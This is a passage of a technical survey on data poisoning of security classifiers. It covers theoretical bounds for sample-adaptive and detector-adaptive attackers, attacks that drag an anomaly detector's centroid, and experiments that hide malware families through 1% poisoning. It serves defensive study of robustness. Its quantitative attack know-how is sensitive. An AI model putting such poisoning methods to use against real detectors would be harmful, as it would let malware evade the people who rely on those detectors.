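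These figures are upper bounds on what is needed, and better proofs might reduce them, but not all the way to $n$. Blanc and Valiant describe a task in which the defender estimates how many files an unknown set contains, when every file is equally common. The defender can estimate the size from repeated files, which start to appear after roughly a thousand draws from a set of a million. An oblivious attacker who removes half of the distribution changes the number of draws needed only by a constant factor. A sample-adaptive attacker can delete the repeats, and the defender then needs on the order of a million examples.

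In this task, the number of training examples needed rises from about $n$ to about $n^2$ when the attacker sees the sample. Ignoring logarithms, the worst-case number at a fixed discrepancy is therefore between $n^2$ and $n^4$. If $n$ is a thousand, $n^2$ is a million examples, which a large vendor could collect.

Some dependence on $k$ is also unavoidable if the defender relies on subsampling. Blanc and Valiant extended a lower bound from the 2022 paper to show that $m$ must sometimes be at least of order $n \ln k/(\ln n)^2$. With 1,000 training examples and 10,000 binary features, that is about 145,000 examples, ignoring constants. Another method could avoid this bound, but its advantage over subsampling would be limited. Blanc and colleagues proved in 2022 that if any method can neutralise the attacker's knowledge using $m$ examples, subsampling can do it with a number of order $m^2$ at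 a fixed discrepancy.

### Tasks in which seeing the sample helps

The file-counting task is artificial, but *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) found a gap in a standard statistical problem. The data come from a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions with standard deviation 1 in every direction, and the defender has to decide whether the mean is zero or at least $a$ away from zero. A security team might face a similar question when checking whether traffic has shifted from its usual pattern.

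Against a sample-adaptive attacker with contamination rate $h$, the number of examples needed is of order

$$\max\left(\frac{\sqrt{d}}{a^2},\ \frac{d h^2}{a^4}\right),$$

up to logarithms. The formula for oblivious attackers is more complicated and, for some values of $h$ and $a$, smaller. With 10,000 dimensions, a shift of 0.01 and a contamination rate just under 1%, a sample-adaptive attacker raises the requirement to about 100 million examples. An oblivious attacker leaves it at about a million, which is also what clean data would require. More generally, when $a$ and $h$ are both close to $1/\sqrt{d}$, a task that takes $n$ examples against an oblivious attacker takes about $n^{4/3}$ against a sample-adaptive one.

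A rough calculation shows why the test needs more examples against a sample-adaptive attacker. The natural test adds the examples together and checks whether the sum is unusually long. Even if the true mean is zero, the sum points in some direction by chance, with a length of about $\sqrt{nd}$. A sample-adaptive attacker sees that direction and adds $hn$ examples that lean towards it, each no further than a clean example might, so none looks suspicious. Together they add about $2hn\sqrt{nd}$ to the squared length of the sum, whereas a real shift adds $n^2a^2$. The real shift stands out only once $n$ exceeds the order of $dh^2/a^4$, the second term in the formula. An oblivious attacker cannot do this because they do not know which direction the sum will point in by chance.

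Canonne and colleagues showed that the gap remains even if the attacker can only add examples. They also found strong evidence that it disappears for algorithms that run in a reasonable time, because a broad family of efficient algorithms needs the larger number of examples even against a Huber attacker. There is no gap for the related task of estimating the mean, which takes about $d/a^2$ examples against either attacker. That is 100 million in the numerical example, so the sample-adaptive attacker makes the easier question require about as many examples as estimating the mean.

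When the task is to decide which of two known distributions on a finite set produced the data, seeing the sample helps an attacker about as much as a slightly higher poisoning rate. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, proved that withstanding a sample-adaptive attacker at a rate of 1% takes, up to a constant factor, no more examples than withstanding an oblivious attacker, who doesn't see the sample, at 1.1%. The same holds for any oblivious rate above 1%, but the constant depends on the gap between the two rates.

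Even a slightly larger contamination budget can make the defender's task much harder. Vallinayagam and colleagues constructed cases in which a tiny increase in the contamination rate multiplies the number of examples needed by a power of the original number. In other cases, a test designed for a rate slightly below the true one fails completely, however much data it receives. For these problems, underestimating the contamination rate is a greater risk to the defender than an attacker who sees the data.

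The most extreme separation occurs in learning an entire distribution. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) require the learner's error to be at most a constant times the contamination rate, plus an amount that shrinks as the sample grows. Earlier work showed that any class of distributions learnable from clean data remains learnable when an oblivious attacker adds examples. Lechner and colleagues found a class for which this fails if the attacker sees the sample first. The attacker makes samples from very different distributions look alike by adding to one the kinds of examples it would otherwise have to delete from another. A single attack of this kind defeats every learner, and the attacker does not need to know the true distribution.

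This does not contradict the equivalence theorem, because the class contains distributions over an unlimited number of possible values. That makes $\ln k$ infinite, so no finite collection is large enough for subsampling. A detector with 10,000 binary features, however, has a finite number of possible inputs. Lechner and colleagues call their problem "somewhat contrived".

None of these separations is about training a classifier. Canonne and colleagues consider a gap in the number of examples unlikely for that task, because an exhaustive search for the best-fitting classifier already tolerates nasty noise. They suggest that keeping the data secret could partly defend against poisoning where gaps do exist. Blanc and Valiant conclude that hiding the data adds little robustness in general. Their view seems closer to the truth for security classifiers, since some of the most damaging attacks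 do not use the sample at all. To flood a rare malware family with false "benign" labels, an attacker needs a rough idea of how common the family is, but does not need to see any of the training set.

### Choosing which examples to corrupt

Malicious and nasty noise differ in what the attacker sees, and only the nasty attacker chooses which examples to replace. With unlimited computing time, these differences change the best achievable error by at most a constant factor. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc and colleagues studied what happens when the learning algorithm must be efficient, meaning that its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

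If the algorithm must work for every distribution of clean data, the two models are essentially equivalent. Suppose an efficient algorithm achieves error $\varepsilon$ under malicious noise at rate $h$. Then an efficient algorithm also exists for nasty noise at the same rate, with error at most

$$1.01\,\bigl(\varepsilon(1-h) + h\bigr).$$

For example, an error of 1% under 1% malicious noise becomes about 2% under 1% nasty noise. Apart from the factor of 1.01, this matches the gap between the best possible errors in the two models for classifiers that do not guess at random. The proof uses Huber and total-variation contamination as intermediate steps, and the subsampling theorem to account for the attacker seeing the sample.

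The result is very different if the algorithm only has to work for one known distribution. Blanc and colleagues proved that for any ratio, say 1,000, there is a learning problem that some efficient algorithm learns to high accuracy under malicious noise at a certain rate, but that no efficient algorithm learns to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at a thousandth of that rate. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography depends on them.

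Such a gap is possible because the information an algorithm needs may be in a small share of the examples. A nasty attacker can use its whole budget on those examples. A malicious attacker has to add false copies with the opposite label instead, which leaves contradictory pairs where the same input has both labels. The algorithm in the proof uses these pairs as evidence of what the attacker did.

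Many algorithms do not use contradictions in this way. If adding the same file once as malware and once as benign never changes an algorithm's output, the gap is at most about a factor of two. For example, an efficient algorithm of this kind that withstands 2% malicious noise can be converted into one that withstands nasty noise at any rate below 1%, with almost the same error. A simple majority vote within each malware family meets this condition, since the pair adds one vote to each side. Drebin's linear rule does not quite meet it, because the pair adds a constant to the training loss only while the file's score is between −1 and 1. Outside that range, the pair pulls the score towards zero.

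The equivalence theorem rules out seeing the sample as the cause of the thousandfold gap. Subsampling preserves efficiency and, with enough data, makes nasty noise no worse than total-variation contamination, whose attacker does not see the sample. By the same reasoning, malicious noise is no worse than Huber contamination. The gap must therefore come from the remaining difference between those two oblivious models, which is that a total-variation attacker can remove chosen kinds of clean example. For a malware detector, whether attackers can withhold informative variants may matter more than whether they can inspect the training set.

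### Independent clean examples

All of these results assume that the clean examples are independent and that the attacker intervenes only once, before training. In 2022, Blanc and colleagues distinguished their question from online settings, where an attacker can change the distribution in response to what the algorithm has done.

Subsampling does not protect against that kind of response. A random subsample of a year's files contains January and December files in about the same proportions as the full collection. If malware authors rewrote their programs in June because of what the detector caught in May, the subsample reflects that change. The equivalence theorem compares two ways of corrupting a single clean distribution, but here the clean distribution depends on the detector.

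## What can be proved when the attacker responds to the detector over time

A malware author who watches a deployed detector can choose each new file based on the last verdict. Theorists model this as a game with many rounds. In each round, the attacker presents a file, the detector classifies it and then learns the true label, and the detector may update before the next round. Most results give an upper bound on the total number of mistakes over the whole game. An error rate on future files would mean little, because the attacker has not chosen those files yet.

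### Five assumptions that fail

The theorems about fixed training sets rely on independence in several places, and a detector-adaptive attacker can undermine all of them.

- The theorems assume that clean examples come from a distribution that does not depend on the detector. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) observed that copies of a computer worm were nearly identical at the time, because no system for generating worm signatures automatically was yet in wide use. Once one is, worm authors have a reason to vary their code. Even malware that nobody wrote to poison a training set is then partly a response to the detector.
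- They assume that past verdicts do not affect which files enter the training set. Under active learning they do, and also when a detector trains only on traffic it has accepted.
- They assume that the attacker corrupts the data once. Over many rounds, an attacker can coordinate the corruptions, so that each poisoned file builds on the shift that earlier ones caused.
- They assume a fixed contamination rate. An attacker who supplies 1% of a year's files, but sends them all in one week, controls about a third of that week's files.
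- They assume that the files the detector will judge come from the same distribution as the clean training data. A detector-adaptive attacker chooses those files after training.

Evasion and poisoning are therefore hard to separate in this setting. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* that every file is a possible attack on the current detector and, afterwards, on its training data.

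### A detector with one number to learn

Suppose every program has a risk score between 0 and 1, and a program is malware exactly when its score is at or above some unknown cut-off. The detector only has to learn the cut-off. The class of possible cut-off rules has VC dimension 1, because a single program can have either label, but if two programs have different scores, the higher-scoring one cannot be benign while the lower-scoring one is malware.

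A detector can easily learn its cut-off from independent data. Suppose it flags a file only if the file scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring malware seen so far. It then errs only when a new file is malware and scores lower than all earlier malware. Among $n+1$ independent files, at most one is malware that scores lower than all the other malware, and each file is equally likely to have arrived last. The chance of a mistake on the newest file is therefore at most $1/(n+1)$, which is below 0.1% after 1,000 files. Over a million files, the expected number of mistakes is at most about 14.

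Now suppose the cut-off is one of 1,024 possible values and an attacker chooses the files. The attacker sends a file with a score in the middle of the range, and the true label turns out to be the opposite of the detector's prediction. Either label leaves 512 possible cut-offs. The attacker keeps halving the remaining range in this way, and after ten files the detector has made ten mistakes and only one cut-off is left.

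All ten labels are correct, because the remaining cut-off agrees with them. A deterministic detector is predictable, so the attacker can work out the whole sequence beforehand and use the final cut-off from the start, without changing the truth along the way. Guessing at random only halves the detector's mistakes, to an average of five against a randomly chosen cut-off.

Ten is also the most mistakes an attacker can force if the detector always follows the majority of the remaining cut-offs, because each mistake then rules out at least half of them. But if the cut-off can be any real number, the attacker can keep bisecting forever and the number of mistakes has no limit, even though the VC dimension is still 1.

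The Littlestone dimension measures this difference. The attacker's plan is a tree, with a file at each branching point and one branch for each label the file might have. The plan works if every path through the tree agrees with some classifier in the class. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree that works, and it equals the number of mistakes an attacker can force on the best deterministic detector. It is 10 for the 1,024 cut-offs and infinite for cut-offs on the real line.

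Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the Littlestone dimension of a real detector is finite, but it may be too large to be useful. With $m$ yes-or-no features there are at most $2^{m^2}$ different linear rules, and following the majority of those rules limits mistakes to $m^2$. For a detector with 10,000 features, that limit is 100 million, while the VC dimension of the same class is 10,001.

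The theory also covers streams in which the attacker controls the labels. Let $L$ be the Littlestone dimension and $T$ the number of rounds. In *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) proved that the best algorithm makes at most order $\sqrt{LT}$ more mistakes than the best fixed classifier in the class. With $L$ = 10 and a million rounds, that is about 3,200 extra mistakes, or 0.3% of the files, if we ignore constants. The bound holds at any contamination rate. However, it counts mistakes against the labels in the stream, including the false ones. If an attacker labels half the malware "benign", the best fixed classifier by that measure may miss a lot of malware.

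### Forced mistakes in learned attack signatures

*Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) applied this kind of reasoning to real security systems that learned worm signatures from samples of network traffic. A signature here is a set of byte patterns, and traffic is malicious if it contains all of them.

The attacker uses decoys, which are harmless patterns that the learning algorithm cannot distinguish from the signature's real ones. Suppose the signature has $n$ patterns, and each is one of $r$ equally plausible candidates, the rest of which are decoys. There are then $r^n$ possible signatures, or 1,024 for five patterns with four candidates each.

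The attacker can use bisection here too, by sending traffic that contains two of the four candidates for one pattern and every candidate for the others. The traffic is malicious only if the real pattern is one of the two, so either label is possible, and each rules out half the candidates for that pattern. A deterministic detector makes two mistakes for each pattern, or ten in all. With $n$ patterns and $r$ candidates for each, it makes $n \log_2 r$ mistakes, and a randomised detector makes at least half as many on average. The Winnow algorithm comes fairly close to this limit, making on the order of $n(\log r + \log n)$ mistakes.

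The attacker can do far more damage if the operator refuses to accept one type of error. A detector that must never raise a false alarm has to pass any traffic that might lack a real pattern. By leaving out one decoy at a time, the attacker can cause $n(r-1)$ misses, or 15 in the example. A detector that must never miss an attack has to flag every combination that could be the signature, and it can raise $r^n - 1$ = 1,023 false alarms before it finds the right one. Security products usually have to keep false positives very low, so the first case is more relevant to them.

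Venkataraman and colleagues make three assumptions that favour the defender: all labels are correct, the true signature never changes, and the detector can update after every mistake. If the detector retrains only once a month, an attacker can reuse a successful variant until the next update, so ten forced mistakes could mean ten months of undetected attacks. If the worm's author can also change the real patterns, the detector may never converge on a signature.

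The limits are weaker when malicious traffic has little in common with normal traffic. Suppose a signature has ten patterns, with four candidates for each, and normal traffic never contains more than half of the patterns together. For detectors that use a linear rule, the number of mistakes an attacker is guaranteed to be able to force falls from 20 to 2, provided that the detector only has to be right about malicious traffic and traffic that normally occurs. An attacker who can mimic normal traffic closely is still guaranteed 20.

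### Dragging a running average

Anomaly detectors learn what is normal, not how to separate two classes. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analysed the kind of detector in Barreno and colleagues' toy model. This kind of detector accepts any point within a fixed radius of the mean of its training data and retrains on the points it accepts. In Kloft and Laskov's version, the mean changes after every new point. The attacker knows the current mean and wants the detector to accept one particular malicious point.

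The most effective poisoned point lies at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the target. Since it is one radius from the mean, adding it to a large collection moves the mean by one radius divided by the number of points. The effect of adding more such points depends on whether the detector ever discards old data.

If it keeps everything, each poisoned point counts for less than the one before. Starting from $n$ clean points, the attacker's first $i$ points move the mean by at most

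$$D = \frac{1}{n+1} + \frac{1}{n+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n+i} \leq \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

radii. Solving for $i$ gives $i \geq n(e^D - 1)$, the bound that Barreno and colleagues had found for their toy detector. With $n$ = 10,000, moving the mean by three radii takes about 191,000 points.

A detector that keeps every point also adjusts very slowly to legitimate change, so in practice it may keep only $n$ points. Kloft and Laskov considered four rules for what to drop. Under the "average-out" rule, the detector subtracts a copy of the current mean to make room for the new point. Each poisoned point then moves the mean by exactly $1/n$ radii, however many came before, so the attacker needs $nD$ points, or 30,000 in the example. Dropping a random point gives the same result on average.

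Dropping the oldest point is probably the most natural choice, since it amounts to training on recent data. Kloft and Laskov argue that the linear result still holds, but a direct calculation is worse for the defender. At first, the points dropped are clean ones near the original mean, so replacing them with poisoned points moves the mean faster than replacing points near the current mean would. Moving the mean three radii takes only about 17,000 poisoned points.

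The remaining rule preserves variety in the data by dropping the point nearest to the new one. In simulations with 100 points, the mean still moved at a steady rate, and in high dimensions it moved faster than under the average-out rule.

These figures assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. Suppose instead that a share $h$ of the incoming points comes from the attacker, and the rest are independent clean points centred on the original mean. Under the average-out rule, each incoming point pushes the mean outwards by $h/n$ radii on average, while the clean points pull it back by $(1-h)D/n$. The two balance when

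$$D = \frac{h}{1-h}.$$

The average displacement never exceeds this value, no matter how long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the mean by only about 0.05 radii. Moving it by three radii takes 75% of the traffic.

This guarantee is much stronger than a minimum number of points, but it depends on assumptions that an attacker who adapts to the detector can break. The share $h$ has to stay constant, and clean traffic has to keep arriving around the original mean. The calculation also assumes that the detector accepts every clean point, but a detector whose mean has moved will reject some clean points on the side it moved away from, and those points no longer pull the mean back.

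To deal with this, Kloft and Laskov add a safeguard. If the false positive rate exceeds a limit $\alpha$, the operator restores an earlier state and stops the updates. The average displacement is then at most

$$\frac{h + \alpha(1-h)}{(1-h)(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $h$ = 5% and $\alpha$ = 0.5%, the figure is 0.058 radii instead of 0.053. The safeguard has little downside for the defender if the operator can reliably measure false positives.

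The test of the theory used 2,950 ordinary web requests recorded at a German research institute and 69 attacks from 20 classes. The detector trained on 1,000 requests, with the radius set to give a false positive rate of 0.1%. The attacks lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the accepted region. According to the formula, an attacker would therefore need to control 5.5% to 15.2% of incoming traffic, depending on the attack. For one exploit with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, a simulated poisoning attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%.

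When the attacker supplied all the new data to a detector that held 250 requests and dropped the nearest point, no attack needed more poisoned points than 35% of the 250. These 2010 results confirm the formula for a simple detector on one small dataset. They also show that the tolerance depends as much on the exploit as on the detector, since an attack that already looks almost normal requires only a small shift.

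### Letting the detector abstain

A detector that must judge every file has no defense against the bisecting attacker. Goel and colleagues let the detector abstain, which in practice might mean sending the file to an analyst. In each round, the attacker either injects a file of their choice or lets a clean file arrive from a fixed distribution. The detector gets no indication of which has happened, but it receives the file's correct label after each round.

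The attacker may inject any number of files. The detector's loss increases with every wrong verdict and every abstention on a clean file, but not with abstentions on injected files. If those abstentions counted, an attacker could increase the loss just by sending more files.

The cut-off example shows why abstention helps. Suppose the detector is given the distribution of clean files' scores. The labels so far leave a gap between the highest-scoring benign file and the lowest-scoring malware, and only files in that gap are in doubt. If fewer than one in $T$ clean files fall in the gap, the detector abstains on any file that does. Over $T$ rounds, it abstains on fewer than one clean file on average.

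If the gap is larger, the detector gives the verdict that would leave the smaller part of the gap if it turned out to be wrong. Each mistake therefore at least halves the share of clean files that fall in the gap. After at most $\log_2 T$ mistakes, or 20 in a million rounds, that share is below $1/T$. The attacker can still send files into the gap, but the detector now abstains on them without penalty.

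For a general class with VC dimension $d$, Goel and colleagues achieved a total error of order $d^2 \log T$ when the detector knows the clean distribution. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) improved this in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*. Their algorithm makes at most

$$\frac{d \ln(1+T)}{\ln(4/3)}$$

mistakes, with at most two clean abstentions on average, even against a detector-adaptive attacker. In a million rounds, that is about 48 mistakes when $d$ = 1 and 4,800 when $d$ = 100. For a linear detector with 10,000 features the bound is about 480,000, nearly half of all rounds.

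Knowing the clean distribution is a strong requirement, and a vendor's archive of vetted files does not meet it. Edelman and Goel (2026) note in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that the method of Goel and colleagues uses exact probabilities, and that the number of clean examples needed to estimate them in the obvious way could grow like $T$ to a power of order $d$.

The detector cannot simply estimate the distribution from its own history either, because the history contains the injected files. In an example from Blanchard and colleagues, the attacker sends many copies of a file whose label the detector already knows. Doubtful files then make up a tiny share of the history, even though their share of the clean files has not changed.

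Edelman and Goel proved that this ignorance causes unavoidable errors even when the VC dimension is 1. In their construction, the $T$ rounds form about $\sqrt{T}$ blocks, each with its own distribution of files. Only one block is clean, and the detector cannot tell which one from the files. The attacker prepares the other blocks in advance and does not need to respond to the detector. An abstention therefore has a chance of about $1/\sqrt{T}$ of falling on a clean file. But in each block about one kind of file in $\sqrt{T}$ has the unexpected label, so until the detector has seen that file, a verdict has a similar chance of being wrong. Whether it abstains or gives verdicts, the detector makes errors of order $\sqrt{T}$ over the game, or about 1,000 in a million rounds if we ignore constants.

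*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gives the first algorithm that works for every class of finite VC dimension when the clean distribution is unknown. It assumes an oblivious attacker, who in this setting fixes all injections in advance. Blanchard and colleagues then determined the best possible tradeoff against such an attacker, up to constant factors. For any $a$ from 0 up to 1, the defender can limit mistakes to order $T^a$ and clean abstentions to order $dT^{1-a}$.

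With $d$ = 100 and a million rounds, the defender could make about 10,000 mistakes and abstain on 10,000 clean inputs, or make 1,000 mistakes and abstain on 100,000 clean inputs. Reducing the mistakes to 100 could mean abstaining on nearly every input.

| Clean distribution | Attacker | Mistakes, order of | Clean abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Detector-adaptive | $d \log T$ | At most 2 on average |
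| Unknown | Oblivious | $T^a$ | Order of $dT^{1-a}$ |
| Unknown, linear classifier with $m$ features | Detector-adaptive | $T^a + m^5 \log^5 T$ | Order of $m^5\, T^{1-a} \log^5 T$ |

The proof for oblivious attackers uses the same idea as the cut-off example with independent data. Blanchard and colleagues show that, in any history, only a limited number of files would make the detector abstain if they had arrived last. If the injected files are fixed, the clean files were equally likely to arrive in any order, so the newest clean file is unlikely to make the detector abstain. The argument fails against a detector-adaptive attacker, because a different order of clean files would have led to different injections.

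Existing results for detector-adaptive attackers use a different method, which needs an extra condition on the class of classifiers. Linear classifiers satisfy it, but with $m = 10{,}000$ features the factor $m^5$ is $10^{20}$, more than the number of files in any real stream. Yu and Blanchard left open whether a useful guarantee exists for every class of finite VC dimension. The best lower bound is the same for both kinds of attacker, so the gap between their guarantees may come from the proof methods more than from any real advantage of responding to the detector.

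All the guarantees bound total error, which limits what they offer against targeted poisoning. Earlier work had shown that an attacker who adds correctly labelled examples to a fixed training set can prevent reliable learning of linear classifiers, even with only two features. Edelman and Goel still obtained a total error of order $T^{2/3}$ for that class, up to logarithmic factors. The results are compatible because an attacker may use many injections to cause a wrong verdict on one clean file, which harms the file's owner but adds only one error to the total.

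If all malware authors respond to the detector, we can treat every malware file as injected and only benign files as clean. In this model, the attacker can control the entire malware class as long as the labels are correct. But the detector can also abstain on every malware file without penalty, and a vendor that receives millions of new files a day cannot have analysts look at all of them.

The model also makes the generous assumption that the detector always learns the true label after a wrong verdict. This holds in Blanchard and colleagues' motivating example, a processor that guesses which way a program will branch, because the correct answer always emerges soon afterwards. They extend their results to the case where labels stay hidden after an abstention, but security teams usually face the reverse, in which an analyst labels the doubtful file and nobody checks the malware that passed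 as benign.

### Random samples from a stream that reacts

A vendor that cannot store or label every file might retrain on a random sample. The subsampling theorem for sample-adaptive attackers covers a collection that the attacker corrupts before the random draw. A detector-adaptive attacker, however, may be able to find out while the stream is still running which files the vendor has kept, for example by testing whether the detector has learned from them.

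Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019) showed in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* that an attacker who sees which files are kept can make a random sample unrepresentative. Suppose the vendor keeps each file with the same probability. The attacker sends a file with a score in the middle of the range, narrows the range to the upper half if the vendor keeps the file and to the lower half if not, and repeats. Every new file therefore scores higher than all the files the vendor has kept and lower than all those it has discarded. At the end, the sample consists of exactly the lowest-scoring files in the stream, even though the vendor chose which files to keep at random.

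Reservoir sampling, in which new files replace random old ones to keep the sample size constant, fails in a similar way. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) bounds the damage by counting every file that ever entered the sample, including those later replaced. For a sample of 1,000 from a stream of a million, that is about 7,900 files on average. Under the attack, these are the lowest-scoring files in the stream, so the final sample comes entirely from the bottom 0.8% or so.

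The attack needs scores with about as many binary digits as there are files in the stream, which is unrealistic. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev proved that when the number of sets whose frequencies matter is finite, a moderately larger sample withstands any attacker. If there are $R$ such sets, a reservoir of

$$\frac{2\left(\ln R + \ln(2/\delta)\right)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

files estimates the frequency of every set to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For the 1,024 cut-offs, about 8,500 files are enough to estimate the share of the stream above every cut-off to within five percentage points, with 95% probability. The length of the stream makes no difference.

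Alon and colleagues showed that a sample of fixed size can stay representative of an adaptively chosen stream of any length if and only if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension $L$. A sample of order $(L + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ is then large enough. For independent data, the same formula holds with the VC dimension in place of $L$. Simple methods achieve this, such as reservoir sampling or keeping each file with a fixed probability. To be representative throughout the stream and not just at the end, a reservoir needs only a small addition that grows with $\log \log T$.

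As with subsampling from a fixed collection, the poisoning rate stays about the same, and the guarantee only prevents the attacker from making the sample worse than the stream. The guarantee also applies to methods that keep files at random, without looking at their contents. Active learning instead selects files based on the current detector's output, so an attacker who can predict that output can influence the selection.

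## Experiments that poison a fixed training set

Each experiment measures how one detector performs under one attack, so the results don't establish how the best possible algorithm would perform under the worst possible attack. Researchers usually train a classifier on clean data, train it again after adding or altering some examples, and compare the two versions on the same test set.

### Attacks on overall accuracy

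In 2012, Biggio and colleagues attacked a support vector machine (SVM), which is trained by the same minimisation as Drebin. They used handwritten digits rather than malware, training the classifier on 100 images to distinguish pairs such as 7 and 1. The attack started with one wrongly labelled image and changed its pixels in the direction that most increased the error on a separate sample. Adding this one image to the training set raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20% in the runs they show. A single random wrong label raised the error much less.

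One poisoned image in 101 is a contamination rate of about 1%, but this figure is hard to apply to a security product. The training set was tiny, with 100 images of 784 pixels each, and the error varied widely between runs. The attacker also knew all the training data and chose the poisoned image's label. Biggio and colleagues did not resolve how an attacker would create a real file with the damaging feature values.

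Spam filters have done badly in larger tests too. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues made SpamBayes unusable by controlling 1% of the training messages. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), Suya, Zhang and colleagues ran four of the strongest known attacks on linear classifiers. The attacker knew the training data and the algorithm, and could add examples equal to 3% of the clean set. On emails from the company Enron, the error of a linear SVM rose from 2.9% to 34.8%. On images of the digits 6 and 9, the same proportion of added examples raised it only from 0.3% to 3.0%.

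*Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2023) tests a much cruder attack. The data were 216,352 Windows files, 140,849 of them malware, with 54 features each. Aryal and colleagues trained eight kinds of model on 85% of the files, then retrained them with the labels flipped on a random 10% or 20% of the training files in each class. The attack changed only the labels and required no knowledge of the models.

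Most of the detectors became less accurate when training labels were flipped. The test accuracy of logistic regression, a linear method, fell from 92.3% to 83.3% with 10% of labels flipped and to 77.6% with 20%. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of similar files, fell from 97.4% to 86.6% and 82.2% at the same levels. Other results are strange. The SVM scored 92.0% on clean data, 67.0% with 10% of labels flipped and 75.4% with 20%. A small neural network improved from 71.9% to 83.3% with 10% flipped. The decision tree scored 59.7% even without poisoning, although calling every file malware would score about 65% if the test set had the same mix of files as the whole collection.

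The size of the drops is also hard to reconcile with theory. Diochnos's bound implies that a learner facing 10% random label errors needs at most about 1.6 times as much data as it would with correct labels. With more than 180,000 training files, an ideal algorithm should lose very little.

The training figures suggest that logistic regression lost very little too. Before the attack, its rule was right about 93.2% of the training files. If 10% of the labels are then wrong at random, an equally good rule should agree with

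$$0.9 \times 93.2\% + 0.1 \times 6.8\% \approx 84.6\%$$

of them. The poisoned model agreed with 84.5%. Its reported test accuracy of 83.3% is close to what it would have scored if a tenth of the test labels had been wrong as well. Aryal and colleagues state that they poisoned only the training data, so the drop may have some other cause. But without a replication, the experiment is weak evidence that random label errors do this much harm.

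### Why some data sets resist

The four attacks that Suya and colleagues tried did about equally well on any one data set, but the damage varied greatly between data sets. This suggests that the damage depends more on the data than on which of these attacks is used. The clean error rate does not explain the difference between data sets. When they removed the 3% of Enron emails closest to the classifier's boundary, the clean error fell to 0.2%, but poisoning added 33.1 percentage points to the error. On the Adult census data, the clean error was 21.5% and poisoning added only 3.2 points.

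Their explanation uses the score that the clean linear classifier gives each example. Three quantities matter:

- the separation, which is the distance between the average scores of the two classes;
- the spread, which is the standard deviation of scores within the classes;
- the permitted range, which is the difference between the highest and lowest scores a poisoned example could have.

For the digits 6 and 9, the separation between the classes is 6.9 times the spread, and the permitted range is about four times the separation. For the Enron emails, the separation is only 1.2 times the spread, and the permitted range is roughly 100 times the separation. Poisoned emails can therefore lie much further out than poisoned digits, relative to the separation.

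Suya and colleagues worked out the optimal attack exactly for a simple case with one feature. Each class has Gaussian scores with the same spread, and the classifier chooses only a cut-off and which side of it to call harmful. The best attack puts all its examples, with the wrong labels, at the two ends of the permitted range, $-u$ and $u$. This either moves the cut-off or makes the algorithm swap which side it calls harmful.

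The hinge loss, which the SVM minimises, shows when a reversal happens. Suppose the two classes lie symmetrically around zero. Under the correct rule, the poisoned examples each cost $1+u$ on average, because they are far out on the wrong side. Under the reversed rule they cost nothing, but the clean examples cost more. Let $G$ be that extra cost per clean example and $\varepsilon$ the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. The algorithm reverses the rule when

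$$\varepsilon(1+u) \geq G.$$

The following two examples use a spread of 1 and a budget of 3%. If the class averages are −3 and 3, which is nearly as well separated as the digits, $G$ is about 4.0 and the attacker needs $u$ to be at least 132. If the averages are −0.6 and 0.6, which is as poorly separated as the Enron classes, $G$ is about 1.0 and $u$ = 32 is enough.

For the well-separated classes, the measured range is four times the separation, which gives a $u$ of about 12, far too small to reverse the rule. The attacker can only move the cut-off, which raises the error from 0.13% to about 0.3%. For the poorly separated classes, the measured range is 100 times the separation, which gives a $u$ of about 60, large enough to reverse the rule.

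This simple case correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. It would give the Enron-like classes an error of 27% before poisoning and 73% afterwards, while the measured errors were 2.9% and 34.8%. Real emails have thousands of features, and their scores are not Gaussian.

For linear classifiers in general, Suya and colleagues proved an upper bound. With the hinge loss, the poisoned classifier's error is at most

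$$L + \varepsilon(1+S),$$

where $L$ is the clean classifier's average loss on clean data and $S$ is the permitted range. With a 3% budget and $S$ = 5, poisoning adds at most 18 percentage points to the clean loss. With $S$ = 100 the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. A low value therefore proves resistance, but a high value does not prove vulnerability.

The experimental evidence is a correlation across seven data sets, none of which contains malware, and a preliminary test in which gradually changing one property of a digit data set gradually changed its vulnerability. For a detector like Drebin, the permitted range would depend on how many heavily weighted strings an author can fit into one app. Filtering out extreme training examples should shrink the range, but on Enron the error still rose to 28.8% with such a filter in place.

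### Hiding one family or one file

A data set that resists overall degradation may still be easy to poison for a narrower purpose. In *Being Single Has Benefits*, Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) tried to hide either a whole malware family or a single malware file from two detectors, one a neural network and the other LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. They used EMBER, a public benchmark with 600,000 labelled Windows files for training, half of them malware, and 2,381 features per file.

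Shapira and colleagues tried to hide each of 234 malware families in turn by adding poisoned examples labelled "benign" whose features resembled the family's. When the poisoned examples made up 1% of the training set, LightGBM's detection rate for the targeted family fell from 95% to 47% on average. If the training set contained no files from that family, the rate fell to 39%. Overall accuracy dropped from 98% to 95%, which a vendor might well notice. They altered feature values directly and acknowledge that some of the resulting programs would not run.

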